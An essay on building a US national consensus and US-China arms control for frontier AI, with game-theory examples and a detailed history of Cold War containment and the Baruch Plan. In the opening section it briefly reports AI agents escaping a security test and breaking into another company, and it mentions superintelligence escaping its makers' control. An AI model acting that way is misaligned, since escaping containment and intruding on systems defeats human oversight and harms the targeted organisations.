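# A national and global response to AI, and what the Cold War can teach about building one

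## The claim that AI needs a Cold War consensus

Since 2023, some American statesmen, historians and AI researchers have proposed that the United States handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI) roughly as it handled Soviet power and nuclear weapons after 1945. The main parties would agree on a domestic policy and keep to it when administrations change. The country would also negotiate limits with its chief rival, now China, while still competing with it. Supporters include former national security advisers to presidents of both parties. Some opponents think the idea is naive, and others accept the Cold War comparison but draw the opposite lesson from it.

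The argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. Companies train these very large programs on vast amounts of data with thousands of specialised chips, and the computing power this takes is called "compute". In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) names five American companies at the front: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. China has its own competitors. Much of the worry is about what may come next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed them at nearly all of it.

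The question became urgent in 2026. Anthropic developed a model, Mythos, that found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system that runs firewalls. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) estimated that the United States would have such a model at least six months before China did. In July, OpenAI's software agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then, the big American technology companies were on course to spend more than $700 billion on AI that year. *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) says this is more than any military budget except the American one. At the end of September, the frontier companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, though Microsoft and Amazon declined. President Trump had just renamed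 AI "Super Intelligence", so the phrase now refers to all AI in official American usage.

### What the proponents ask for

Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy under Richard Nixon and negotiated arms limits with Moscow, published the best-known statement of the claim in October 2023 with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union shared some interests even though each saw the other as a mortal threat. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and each wanted the other to keep firm control of its own arsenal. Once each could destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD), both also had reason to avoid a war that neither would survive.

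For AI, Kissinger and Allison want "first a national, then an international, discussion". A commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies would propose mandatory rules, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese presidents would talk privately, advised by scientists from both countries. An international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, would come later. Kissinger and Allison want both countries to exercise restraint while they continue to compete, and they reject a halt. They compare Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for abolition to nuclear-era schemes that failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty.

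Kissinger had been gloomier in 2019. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) reports that he told an audience at MIT that AI weapons might prove harder to control than nuclear ones, because states would develop them in secret and "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". The 2023 article does not answer that objection. It notes that limits on nuclear forces emerged where each side could check what the other was doing, but concedes that AI is difficult to observe.

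The record they draw on runs from the first atomic bombs to the end of the Soviet Union. Its main dates are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | The Soviet Union rejects an American plan to put atomic weapons under an international authority |
| 1947 | The diplomat George Kennan publishes the case for containment, the policy of preventing the spread of Soviet power without open war |
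| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its own bomb |
| 1962 | The two powers come close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba |
| 1963 | They agree, with Britain, to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature, to stop the bomb spreading to more states |
| 1972 | The two powers limit missile defences and cap their missile launchers |
| 1979 | They sign a further treaty limiting launchers |
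| 1987 | They agree to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles |
| 1991 | They sign a treaty reducing long-range nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union dissolves |

The test ban came seventeen years after the Soviet refusal of 1946, and the first cap on missile launchers came nine years after that. Anyone who wants AI limits within a few years is asking for much faster agreement than the Cold War produced.

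Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among the companies and one between the United States and China, and wants limits on both now. Under his plan, the companies would bind themselves to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, since criminals and hostile states are certain to use them. The two governments would move to détente, the 1970s term for easing tension between rivals, based on arms control. They would use their joint lead to keep models as powerful as Mythos from spreading, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

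Ferguson's reasoning about timing is shakier. He likens 2026 to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic weapons. The Soviets, he writes, would not discuss arms limits until they had caught up in strategic forces, which is why agreements waited until the 1970s. Yet he argues that China should want talks at once because it is behind, and so exposed to an American first move. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, and it refused. Ferguson's answer is that Truman's government held back during its monopoly and Trump's shows far less sign of doing so, which gives Beijing more to fear. That fear might lead China to negotiate, but he acknowledges that it might also push China to seize control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make the most advanced chips. His claim that agreements had to wait for parity is also too broad. It fits the caps on strategic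 forces, but the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both came in the 1960s.

Others ask for change on the same scale. NonZero Newsletter called for a reorientation of foreign policy comparable to the one that followed Kennan's article. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a PBS interview that AI talks with China would have to be as serious, technical and sustained as those of the Cold War. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, describes the nuclear comparison behind these proposals as now everywhere in Washington, but disputes parts of it.

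### Agreement at home and agreement with a rival

The phrase "Cold War consensus" can mean either a national consensus or arms control. A national consensus is an agreement among a country's main parties on the country's basic aim in responding to a danger, and it is durable enough to survive a change of government. Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit weapons or their use while the rivalry continues. A country can have one without the other. For example, Americans could all agree on outbuilding China without the two countries agreeing to any limits. The American and Chinese presidents could also agree to limits that half of Congress would reject.

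Part of a national consensus on AI may already exist. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, written after a week of discussions among former officials and business leaders at Aspen, Allison (2024) found the American national security community "virtually unanimous" that the country must remain the leader. Allison agrees but also argues for arms control. He credits decades of work by Democratic and Republican administrations with avoiding nuclear war, but doubts that Washington could now direct the AI companies as it once directed work on nuclear weapons. He thinks public confidence in government is too low and politicians depend too heavily on rich donors.

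Some writers want unity so that America can win the competition in AI, and they show little interest in limiting the technology. After a bipartisan commission told Congress in 2021 that America was not ready to compete in AI, MacroPolo's *American Leadership on AI Requires a Partisan Cease Fire* (2021) called for a truce between the parties. Arthur Herman, a historian at the Hudson Institute, wants a national strategy aimed at "American AI supremacy". He argues that China directs all its AI work towards global hegemony, and that its surge has made Kissinger's hopes for international constraints look "even more illusory". He believes a deliberate American pause would give China an advantage. In *How to Win the AI War*, Herman also warns against copying Chinese state control, so the unity he wants does not include government command of the industry.

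In polling that Ferguson cites, 76 per cent of Americans think AI needs regulation, and close to 80 per cent of Trump voters want more of it. Yet the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 set the goal of "global AI dominance" and told Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. Public support for regulation will become a national consensus only if the parties turn it into a policy that both will keep, which will be difficult. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a president's veto takes 67, along with 290 in the House.

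There is some middle ground between the camps. Two former White House AI advisers from different parties wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026) that the United States was competing with authoritarian powers and also lacked a strong plan against AI's dangers.

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, distinguishes a race with China for economic and military supremacy from a race towards superintelligence, in which humanity competes against its own creations. "Conflating these races invites catastrophe," he says. He wants the United States to win the first through tighter export controls (legal limits on selling listed technology abroad, here advanced chips) and rapid military adoption of AI. He argues that nobody can win a race to build a machine that no one knows how to control, so he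 also wants a "grand bargain" with Beijing and a treaty on AGI. Beall (2025) made the same distinction before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that June. At the hearing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued similarly in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) that the United States must win but also has to get safety right.

Beall's distinction clears up much confusion about aims, but in practice the same companies, chips and models are involved in both races, and a Chinese official looking at an American export control has no obvious way to tell which race it belongs to. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raised this difficulty in reply to Kissinger and Allison, concluding that Washington was unlikely to persuade Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while enforcing controls that single out China. A national consensus built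 around chip controls might therefore make agreement with China harder to reach.

Even so, a formal treaty needs support at home, because the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds vote. Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government, calls a treaty a non-starter for that reason. He told Liron Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that he expects Trump and Xi to deal with each other directly, and only after an AI disaster that kills people.

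A columnist in the Hindustan Times distrusts the urgency on all sides. The columnist argues that treating each decision as an all-or-nothing bet on American survival is likely to produce bad policy, and sees little sign so far that China wants to manage AI jointly. The columnist is also confident that AI will strain China's one-party system more than America's constitution, but admits that this is an intuition.

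### When restraint pays

Much of the disagreement depends on what each country expects the other to do. The following example illustrates this with hypothetical payoffs, where a higher number means a better outcome for the country making the choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival shows restraint, then restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if p exceeds 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. Two governments that would both rather hold back will still race if each puts the other's chance of restraint at 60 per cent.

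The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, because a lone racer might gain lasting military superiority. If its rival holds back, a country gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, and if its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so trust no longer helps, and both countries end up with 2 when they could each have had 4.

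People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about which of these games they are in. Allison says each Cold War power most wanted to be the only one with nuclear weapons, then one of two, then one of several. That ranking makes the contest to be the only nuclear power a prisoner's dilemma, but it also explains why the two powers could still cooperate to keep the weapons from everyone else. The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most*, thinks the stakes are higher with AI, because better AI builds better AI and a country that falls behind may never catch up. If he is right, the payoff for being left behind is well below 0. Setting it at −6 in the first table raises the trust that restraint requires from 2/3 to 8/9. Beall's race to superintelligence has the opposite effect, because building a machine first is less valuable if it escapes its makers' control.

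Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, can change the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors or satellites catch a cheat before it gains a decisive lead, the other side resumes racing and both get 2. If the chance of catching it in time is d, cheating on a rival who complies is worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d, while complying is worth 4. Complying is therefore the better choice once d exceeds 1/3.

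Some trust is still necessary, because the rival might cheat anyway. But detection also protects the honest side, raising its payoff from 0 to 2 whenever the rival is caught cheating. The honest side must now believe that the chance of its rival showing restraint is at least 2(1 − d)/(1 + d), which is 2/3 when d is 1/2 and 2/9 when d is 4/5.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) in effect sets p near zero. It argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it means to cheat, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did under nuclear agreements, while American law holds Americans to the bargain. No treaty is worth having if China would cheat whatever the odds of discovery, but if it would cheat because it expects to gain, d matters more than Chinese intentions. According to Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, constant contact between leaders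 and a reliable count of warheads and launchers, checked by surveillance, let the two sides strike a rough balance in the Cold War.

For AI, d is probably low at present. Harris says the technology to confirm a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not yet exist, and if Thiessen is right about self-improving AI, "in time" could mean within a short interval. Instead of a treaty, some strategists propose threatening to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). But a state still has to detect such a bid before it can sabotage it.

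## How the United States agreed on containment, 1946–1958

At the start of 1946 the United States had no settled policy towards the Soviet Union, its ally until a few months before. By 1958 both parties supported permanent alliances, a large peacetime military and heavy federal spending on science, and both gave the Soviet threat as the reason. They came to agree in stages during the Truman and Eisenhower presidencies and the Korean War.

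### A diagnosis and a Republican partner

On 22 February 1946, George Kennan, who was in charge of the American embassy in Moscow, cabled Washington an analysis of Soviet conduct now known as the Long Telegram (*The Charge in the Soviet Union (Kennan) to the Secretary of State*, 1946). Kennan thought Soviet leaders needed a hostile outside world to justify their dictatorship, so no concession would win a lasting settlement. But he also thought they avoided unnecessary risks, were much weaker than the West as a whole, and usually withdrew when they met strong resistance. He concluded that a united West could hold them back without a general war.

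Officials in Washington paid less attention to Kennan's advice about how the country should act at home. He wanted the government to explain the Soviet problem plainly, because he believed there would be "far less hysterical anti-Sovietism" if Americans understood it. He thought solving domestic problems would do more against Moscow than any number of diplomatic notes. The greatest danger, he wrote, was that Americans would "become like those with whom we are coping".

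The first big request to Congress came a year later. On 21 February 1947 Britain told the State Department that it could no longer pay to support Greece, which was fighting communist rebels, or Turkey, which was under Soviet pressure over the straits to the Black Sea. President Harry Truman, a Democrat, wanted the United States to take over Britain's role. But the Republicans controlled Congress and had promised voters spending cuts, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *The Truman Doctrine*.

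At a White House briefing, Secretary of State George Marshall gave congressional leaders humanitarian reasons for aid to Greece and Turkey. *The Truman Doctrine Speech* (Kernell 1976) describes their response as chilly until Marshall's deputy, Dean Acheson, argued for the aid in strongly anti-communist terms. Acheson warned that if the two countries fell, communism would probably spread to Iran and as far as India. According to the National Archives' *Truman Doctrine (1947)*, the legislators agreed to back the aid if Truman stressed to Congress and on the radio how severe the crisis was.

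Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, supposedly told Truman that he would have to "scare hell out of the country", but the attribution is doubtful. The U.S. State Department's *The Truman Doctrine and the Marshall Plan* says Truman himself wanted to scare people. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reports a more measured reply, in which Vandenberg promised support if Truman would repeat Acheson's warning to Congress and the country. Whoever used the phrase, Truman won Republican votes by alarming the public.

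Truman complained that the first draft of his speech sounded like an investment prospectus, and he changed "should" to "must" in its key sentence. On 12 March 1947 he asked Congress for $400 million and said that the United States must support free peoples resisting subjugation. Two weeks later, 84 per cent of Americans in a Gallup survey had heard or read about the speech. Kernell also found that more than half now named foreign affairs as the country's most important problem, up from barely a fifth three months earlier. The speech won the aid, but by late summer Americans again ranked domestic problems above foreign affairs.

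Vandenberg had opposed foreign commitments until January 1945, when he announced his change of mind in the Senate. He brought other Republicans with him. In a speech in Cleveland, he said that partisan politics had mostly "stopped at the water's edge", but he left room for "earnest, honest, even vehement" differences over policy. He also expected to help write that policy.

The Marshall Plan to rebuild Western Europe shows how this worked. Marshall proposed it on 5 June 1947, and a month later only 54 per cent of the public had heard of it. The administration wanted Congress to authorise $17 billion over four years. Vandenberg had that figure removed so that Congress would vote money a year at a time, and he insisted on a separate agency run by a businessman. The job went to Paul Hoffman, a Republican who ran the Studebaker car company. A communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948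 helped overcome the remaining resistance, and Truman signed the law on 3 April. The plan eventually cost about $13 billion. A historian writing for the History News Network believes it would never have passed without the partnership between Marshall and Vandenberg.

### What the allies gained

Western European governments wanted protection as well as money. In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence pact in Brussels, partly to show Congress that they would contribute to their own defence. Vandenberg then drafted a resolution supporting American association with such pacts, and the Senate passed it that June with large majorities in both parties. Later that month the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. In April 1949 twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of NATO.

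The allies got a looser promise than they had hoped for. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of the North Atlantic Treaty and Subsequent Accessions* explains that they wanted an explicit commitment to military help, while senators wanted to keep the power to declare war. Under Article V, each member would treat an attack on one as an attack on all but decide for itself what action was necessary. Because the Senate had weakened the guarantee, some European governments put more value on the American weapons that were to come with it. Kennan had foreseen their priorities when he wrote that many Europeans cared less about abstract freedom than about security.

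Acheson, by then secretary of state, told the Foreign Relations Committee that there would have been no treaty without its members' help. The committee approved the treaty 13 to 0. The two senators who opposed it hardest at the hearings, Forrest Donnell and Arthur Watkins, were not on the committee and had played no part in the drafting. Robert Taft, the leading conservative Republican, voted against the treaty because he thought it obliged Americans to pay for arming Europe. The Senate rejected his side's attempt to disclaim that obligation, 74 to 21.

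When a senator asked whether the United States would have to send substantial numbers of troops to Europe more or less permanently, Acheson replied with "a clear and absolute 'No'". But within two years Truman was sending four more divisions, over fierce Republican protests.

The Senate's votes show how opposition changed:

| Measure | For | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations Charter, 1945 | 89 | 2 | 2% |
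| Aid to Greece and Turkey, 1947 | 67 | 23 | 26% |
| Marshall Plan, 1948 | 69 | 17 | 20% |
| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | 82 | 13 | 14% |
| Greece and Turkey join NATO, 1952 | 73 | 2 | 3% |
| West Germany joins NATO, 1955 | 76 | 2 | 3% |

Almost every senator supported an international organisation in 1945. Two years later, a quarter of senators opposed a policy that was directed at a specific opponent and cost money. Opposition shrank with each later vote, but the comparison is rough because admitting a new member to an alliance is easier than creating one.

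### Laws, money and a change of government

Congress passed the first of the lasting statutes, the Atomic Energy Act, in August 1946, before the Truman Doctrine. The Act gave a new civilian commission control of the bomb programme and ownership of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and of the plants that made it. The United States proposed international ownership that same summer, in the Baruch Plan. A joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. Vandenberg again brokered a compromise, this time between senators who wanted civilian control and those who wanted a role for the armed forces, which got a formal liaison committee. The Act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and it stopped the United States from sharing that information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped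 build the bomb.

The National Security Act of 1947 put the armed services under a secretary of defence. It also created the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council, where the president and senior officials meet to settle foreign and military policy. Later presidents inherited these bodies even if they disagreed with Truman.

The money for containment came last. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and communists took power in China. Truman ordered a policy review, and Paul Nitze of the State Department led the drafting of the resulting paper, NSC-68, which reached Truman in April 1950. NSC-68 described a struggle over the survival of civilisation and called for a rapid build-up of conventional and nuclear forces, a far more military form of containment than Kennan had wanted. Acheson later wrote that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top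 government'".

Truman was not persuaded. He wanted to restrain defence spending, so he asked how much the plan would cost, which NSC-68 had not stated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* says the paper might have mattered little if North Korea had not invaded South Korea on 25 June, and Acheson said that "Korea saved us." After the invasion, Truman sent troops and NSC-68 became official policy.

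The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), an advocacy group that defends NSC-68, says the document's central recommendation was to raise defence spending from about $13 billion a year to as much as $50 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that the country spent $58 billion on defence in the 1951 fiscal year, but that cannot be actual spending. The U.S. government's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2006, Historical Tables* puts all defence and international spending that year at 8.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), up from 6.7 per cent in 1950. That was roughly $27 billion in an economy of about $320 billion. Congress was approving money faster than the military could spend it. Defence spending peaked at about $53 billion in 1953 and never fell back to its old level. It was $47 billion in 1961, half the federal budget, according to Macmillan's *National Defense Spending, 1940–1965*.

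Containment faced a harder test when the Republicans took power. Their 1952 platform had condemned it as "negative, futile and immoral". Dwight Eisenhower, the party's candidate, had commanded NATO's forces and had run partly to keep the nomination from Taft. In the summer of 1953, as president, he had three teams of officials and officers argue for different strategies, in an exercise known as Solarium after the White House room where it began. Kennan's team argued for continuing containment, another for drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war if Moscow crossed it, and the third for winning territory back from communism.

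Eisenhower kept containment but relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which cost less than a large army. He adopted this strategy in October 1953, and defence spending fell to about $43 billion by 1955. His party's platform had promised to abandon containment, and he rejected that promise after hearing its supporters' best case. If Taft had won the nomination and the presidency, the outcome could easily have been different.

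In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Eisenhower thought the public alarm excessive, but within a year he and a Democratic Congress had created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), to fund military research too speculative for the individual services, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), to run a civilian space programme. They also enacted the National Defense Education Act, which put about $1 billion into student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Quarrels over race, religion and local control had blocked most federal aid to schools for years, and calling the act a defence measure helped it pass.

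### Whether and when there was a consensus

Historians usually date the "Cold War consensus" from the late 1940s to the late 1960s, when the Vietnam War broke it. Some contemporaries never joined it. Henry Wallace, Franklin Roosevelt's former vice-president, attacked the Truman Doctrine on national radio the day after Truman announced it, and called Truman the best salesman communism ever had. In 1948 he ran for president against Truman and won about 2 per cent of the vote. The columnist Walter Lippmann predicted that containment would tie the United States to weak and unreliable client governments around the world.

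In *Building the Cold War Consensus* (1998), the political scientist Benjamin Fordham argues that the parties came together through a political bargain, not simply because they recognised a common danger. His evidence is a statistical analysis of the economic interests behind support for Truman's foreign policy and a history of the months from summer 1949 to winter 1951. In his account, the administration needed conservative votes for rearmament and won them by making concessions on domestic policy. He treats three developments as parts of this bargain: the military budget more than tripled in 1950, plans for national health care disappeared from the agenda, and the official campaign against radicals intensified.

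The fact that both happened in the same year does not prove a trade, and opponents had already stalled Truman's health plan in 1949. Truman also resisted some of what conservatives wanted. In September 1950 he vetoed the Internal Security Act, which required communist organisations to register with the government, but Congress overrode him. Still, Fordham explains why senators facing the same threat disagreed about it, which an account based on Soviet behaviour does not. In a related article, *Economic Interests, Party, and Ideology in Early Cold War Era U.S. Foreign Policy*, Fordham argues that economic interests shaped the debate even at the height of the rivalry. The historian Curt Cardwell goes further and explains NSC-68 itself largely by economic aims, including the part rearmament played in the postwar recovery.

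Ronald Krebs (2015), in *How Dominant Narratives Rise and Fall*, tried to date the consensus by measuring it in newspaper editorials. His assistants collected nearly 9,100 editorials on foreign affairs, published between 1945 and 1991 in the liberal New York Times and the conservative Chicago Tribune. They sampled every fifth day, or every third where a paper had published too few. Coders then filled in a 14-point questionnaire on each editorial, including whether it presented communist powers as aggressive or peaceful, whether it presented them as a single bloc or a divided one, and whether it suggested Americans should worry if another country went communist. Krebs turned the answers into scores and tracked the gap between the two papers over time. Because the papers stood at opposite ends of respectable opinion, a belief found in both could count as consensus.

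A second coder checked a sample from each year, and the pairs agreed 78 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement was chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. Kappa is (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. It averaged 0.49, which implies that coders answering at random would have agreed on about 57 per cent of the items. A kappa of 0.49 is good enough to show broad movements across thousands of editorials, but it is weak support for any precise year.

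*How Dominant Narratives Rise and Fall* finds that the consensus formed well into the 1950s and was eroding before large American forces went to Vietnam in 1965. The consensus was also narrower than usually described. In *Tracing the Cold War consensus* (2015), Krebs identifies its core as a shared view of the communist adversary and of a world in which events in one country affected all the others. The newspapers did not share a view of America's own role until the turmoil over Vietnam.

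His late date for the consensus fits the Senate votes. A senator could support aid to Greece in 1947 without accepting a general theory of the world, and agreement on particular measures seems to have come first. If a consensus must survive a change of government to count as national, this one cannot date from before 1953.

More surprisingly, Krebs found that setbacks in Korea strengthened containment, whereas the standard view is that a disaster discredits the ruling idea and clears the way for a new one. Republican hawks could have attacked the war as a waste of lives in a place that did not matter. Instead, they blamed Truman for applying containment inconsistently and leaving East Asia exposed, so the strongest potential critics of a global policy ended up demanding more of it. The successful resolution of the Cuban Missile Crisis, by contrast, gave politicians room to question the old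 assumptions.

This does not contradict Acheson's remark that Korea saved the policy. The invasion secured the money, and the frustrating war that followed settled the argument about what the money was for. Both helped a policy that officials had already prepared. Krebs's theory concerns how wars and diplomatic crises turn out once a government has justified its part in them to the public, so it is less useful for surprises such as the Soviet bomb test or Sputnik, in which no American mission could succeed or fail. His method may also be out of date. Duck of Minerva (2017), a political science blog, doubts that a study of this kind would work now that the media are so fragmented, and points to a long-standing gap between elite and popular views of foreign policy.

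### What the consensus cost

Nine days after his speech to Congress, Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal employees. Over the next six years the government checked more than four million people and dismissed a few hundred, while thousands resigned or withdrew their applications. In February 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed that the State Department was full of communists. His accusations and others like them ended careers in government, universities and film, and the State Department lost several of its best China specialists. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission stripped Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, of his security clearance, partly because he had opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Even the education law that followed Sputnik required students who wanted a loan to swear that they did not support overthrowing the government.

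Scholars dispute whether Truman brought this on himself. The historian Richard Freeland argued that the alarm of March 1947 created a fear that Truman could not calm, and that it made McCarthyism unavoidable. Kernell tried to check the claim against the Gallup survey taken two weeks after the speech. The survey was an imperfect test because its questions about communism covered only communists inside the United States, not a Soviet threat. But domestic worries quickly returned in the polls, which makes it hard to believe that one speech frightened the country for years. Freeland's case is stronger if it includes the loyalty programme, which gave Americans daily reason to think their own government might be full of traitors.

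The consensus also made it safer for politicians of both parties to overstate the Soviet threat than to question it. After Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, accused Eisenhower of letting a "missile gap" open. Secret photographs from spy planes gave Eisenhower reason to doubt the gap, but he would not publish them. By September 1961, satellite pictures had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

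Secrecy made mistakes harder to correct. Nitze had hoped that Truman would publish NSC-68 to win public support for rearmament, but it stayed classified until 1975. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group hostile to the policy, argues that an open debate might have changed American foreign policy.

By 1964 Congress was so used to agreement that it passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorised force in Vietnam, with two dissenting votes in the Senate and none in the House. In *Immaculate Deception*, Peace (2020) calls the Truman Doctrine a "foundational deception" of the same kind as that resolution. By Krebs's dating, the shared view of communism was already breaking up by then, which complicates the charge. But he also found that most mainstream critics of the war called it a misuse of containment, or not worth the sacrifice, and did not question containment itself.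 Few influential people asked whether a communist Vietnam would threaten the United States at all.

Defenders reply that the policy worked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* credits containment with winning the Cold War. Western Europe recovered, the two powers never fought each other directly, and the Soviet system eventually collapsed because of the internal weaknesses Kennan had described. On McCarthyism, defenders can point out that Soviet spies had penetrated the American government and the atomic bomb project, and that McCarthy's targets included Marshall and Acheson, who had done as much as anyone to build the policy. The United States continued containment after the Senate condemned McCarthy in 1954.

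These are good arguments for containment as Kennan first described it, but weaker ones for everything done in its name. Eisenhower cut the defence budget by about a fifth in two years without losing an ally, and nobody has shown that the loyalty boards or the extra missiles were needed for the result.

### Five conditions

The case suggests five conditions for a national consensus. Each comes with a question that makes it possible to check another case against this one:

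| Condition | Question to ask of another case |
|---|---|
| A named adversary | Do both parties name the same opponent and describe the danger in similar terms? |
| A partner in the opposition party | Does a senior opponent of the president help write the policy and bring votes to it? |
| A shock | Has an event forced a decision on a plan that already existed? |
| Statutes | Has Congress created bodies or duties that the next president will inherit? |
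| Public money | Has Congress kept paying, year after year, even when other programmes lost out? |

We cannot tell from one case whether all five conditions are necessary, and they did not matter equally at every stage. The first two were enough to pass the Truman Doctrine and the Marshall Plan, but rearmament on the scale of NSC-68 also needed the third. Having an adversary also caused much of the harm, since anyone who doubted a particular programme could look like a friend of Moscow. This condition is awkward for AI because some Americans name China as the adversary and others name the technology.

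The partner may be the hardest of the five to create deliberately. Vandenberg fell ill in 1949 and died in April 1951, during a bitter fight over China, Korea and sending troops to Europe. The Republicans returned to supporting containment only when they had a president of their own who believed in it.

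## The Baruch Plan and international ownership of a dangerous technology

In the summer of 1946, while Congress was putting the American bomb programme under a civilian commission, the Truman administration offered to place the bomb under international control. Its proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have given a United Nations (UN) agency control of every activity in the world that could lead to a bomb.

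In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt, without success, to open talks with Moscow about the bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, also argued for talks five weeks after Hiroshima. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he guessed that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb. He thought the date mattered less than whether the Soviets would by then be willing partners. He expected a secret arms race if the United States kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

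Stimson wanted Truman to talk to Britain and then make Moscow a direct offer. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and would lock away the bombs it had. None of the three would use a bomb unless all agreed. Stimson thought the Soviets would not take seriously a plan that came out of a conference of many small states, so he wanted to bring in the UN last.

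Stimson's memorandum included no way of checking that anyone had stopped work on the bomb. It also confused the cabinet, and some of those who discussed it thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first hoped to use the American monopoly to put diplomatic pressure on the Soviets, but changed his mind when it won him nothing. In December 1945 he got Stalin's agreement to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, the kind of forum Stimson had advised against.

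### Why inspection was not enough

The United States now needed a proposal to put to the commission. Byrnes gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which turned to a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the board, and Robert Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, set out the resulting proposal that March.

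The board first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Most of the steps in producing atomic power are also steps in producing a bomb, so a ban would depend on each government's word about how it intended to use the material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cites an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. Able scientists would not want the job, and the inspectors would fall behind the science and be unable to look for processes they had never heard of. The board's deepest objection was that national programmes would sustain the rivalry between governments, because each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

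It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and carry out its own research, including on explosives. Countries could still operate safer reactors and laboratories under licence.

International ownership would make a violation much easier to recognise. If countries may enrich uranium, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant still has to prove what it is for, whereas if only the Authority may do so, a plant run by anyone else is already a violation. In the earlier example, ownership raises d, the chance of catching a cheat in time, even if the inspectors' instruments are no better. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized one would reveal its intentions, and the other countries would have plants within reach that they could use to respond.

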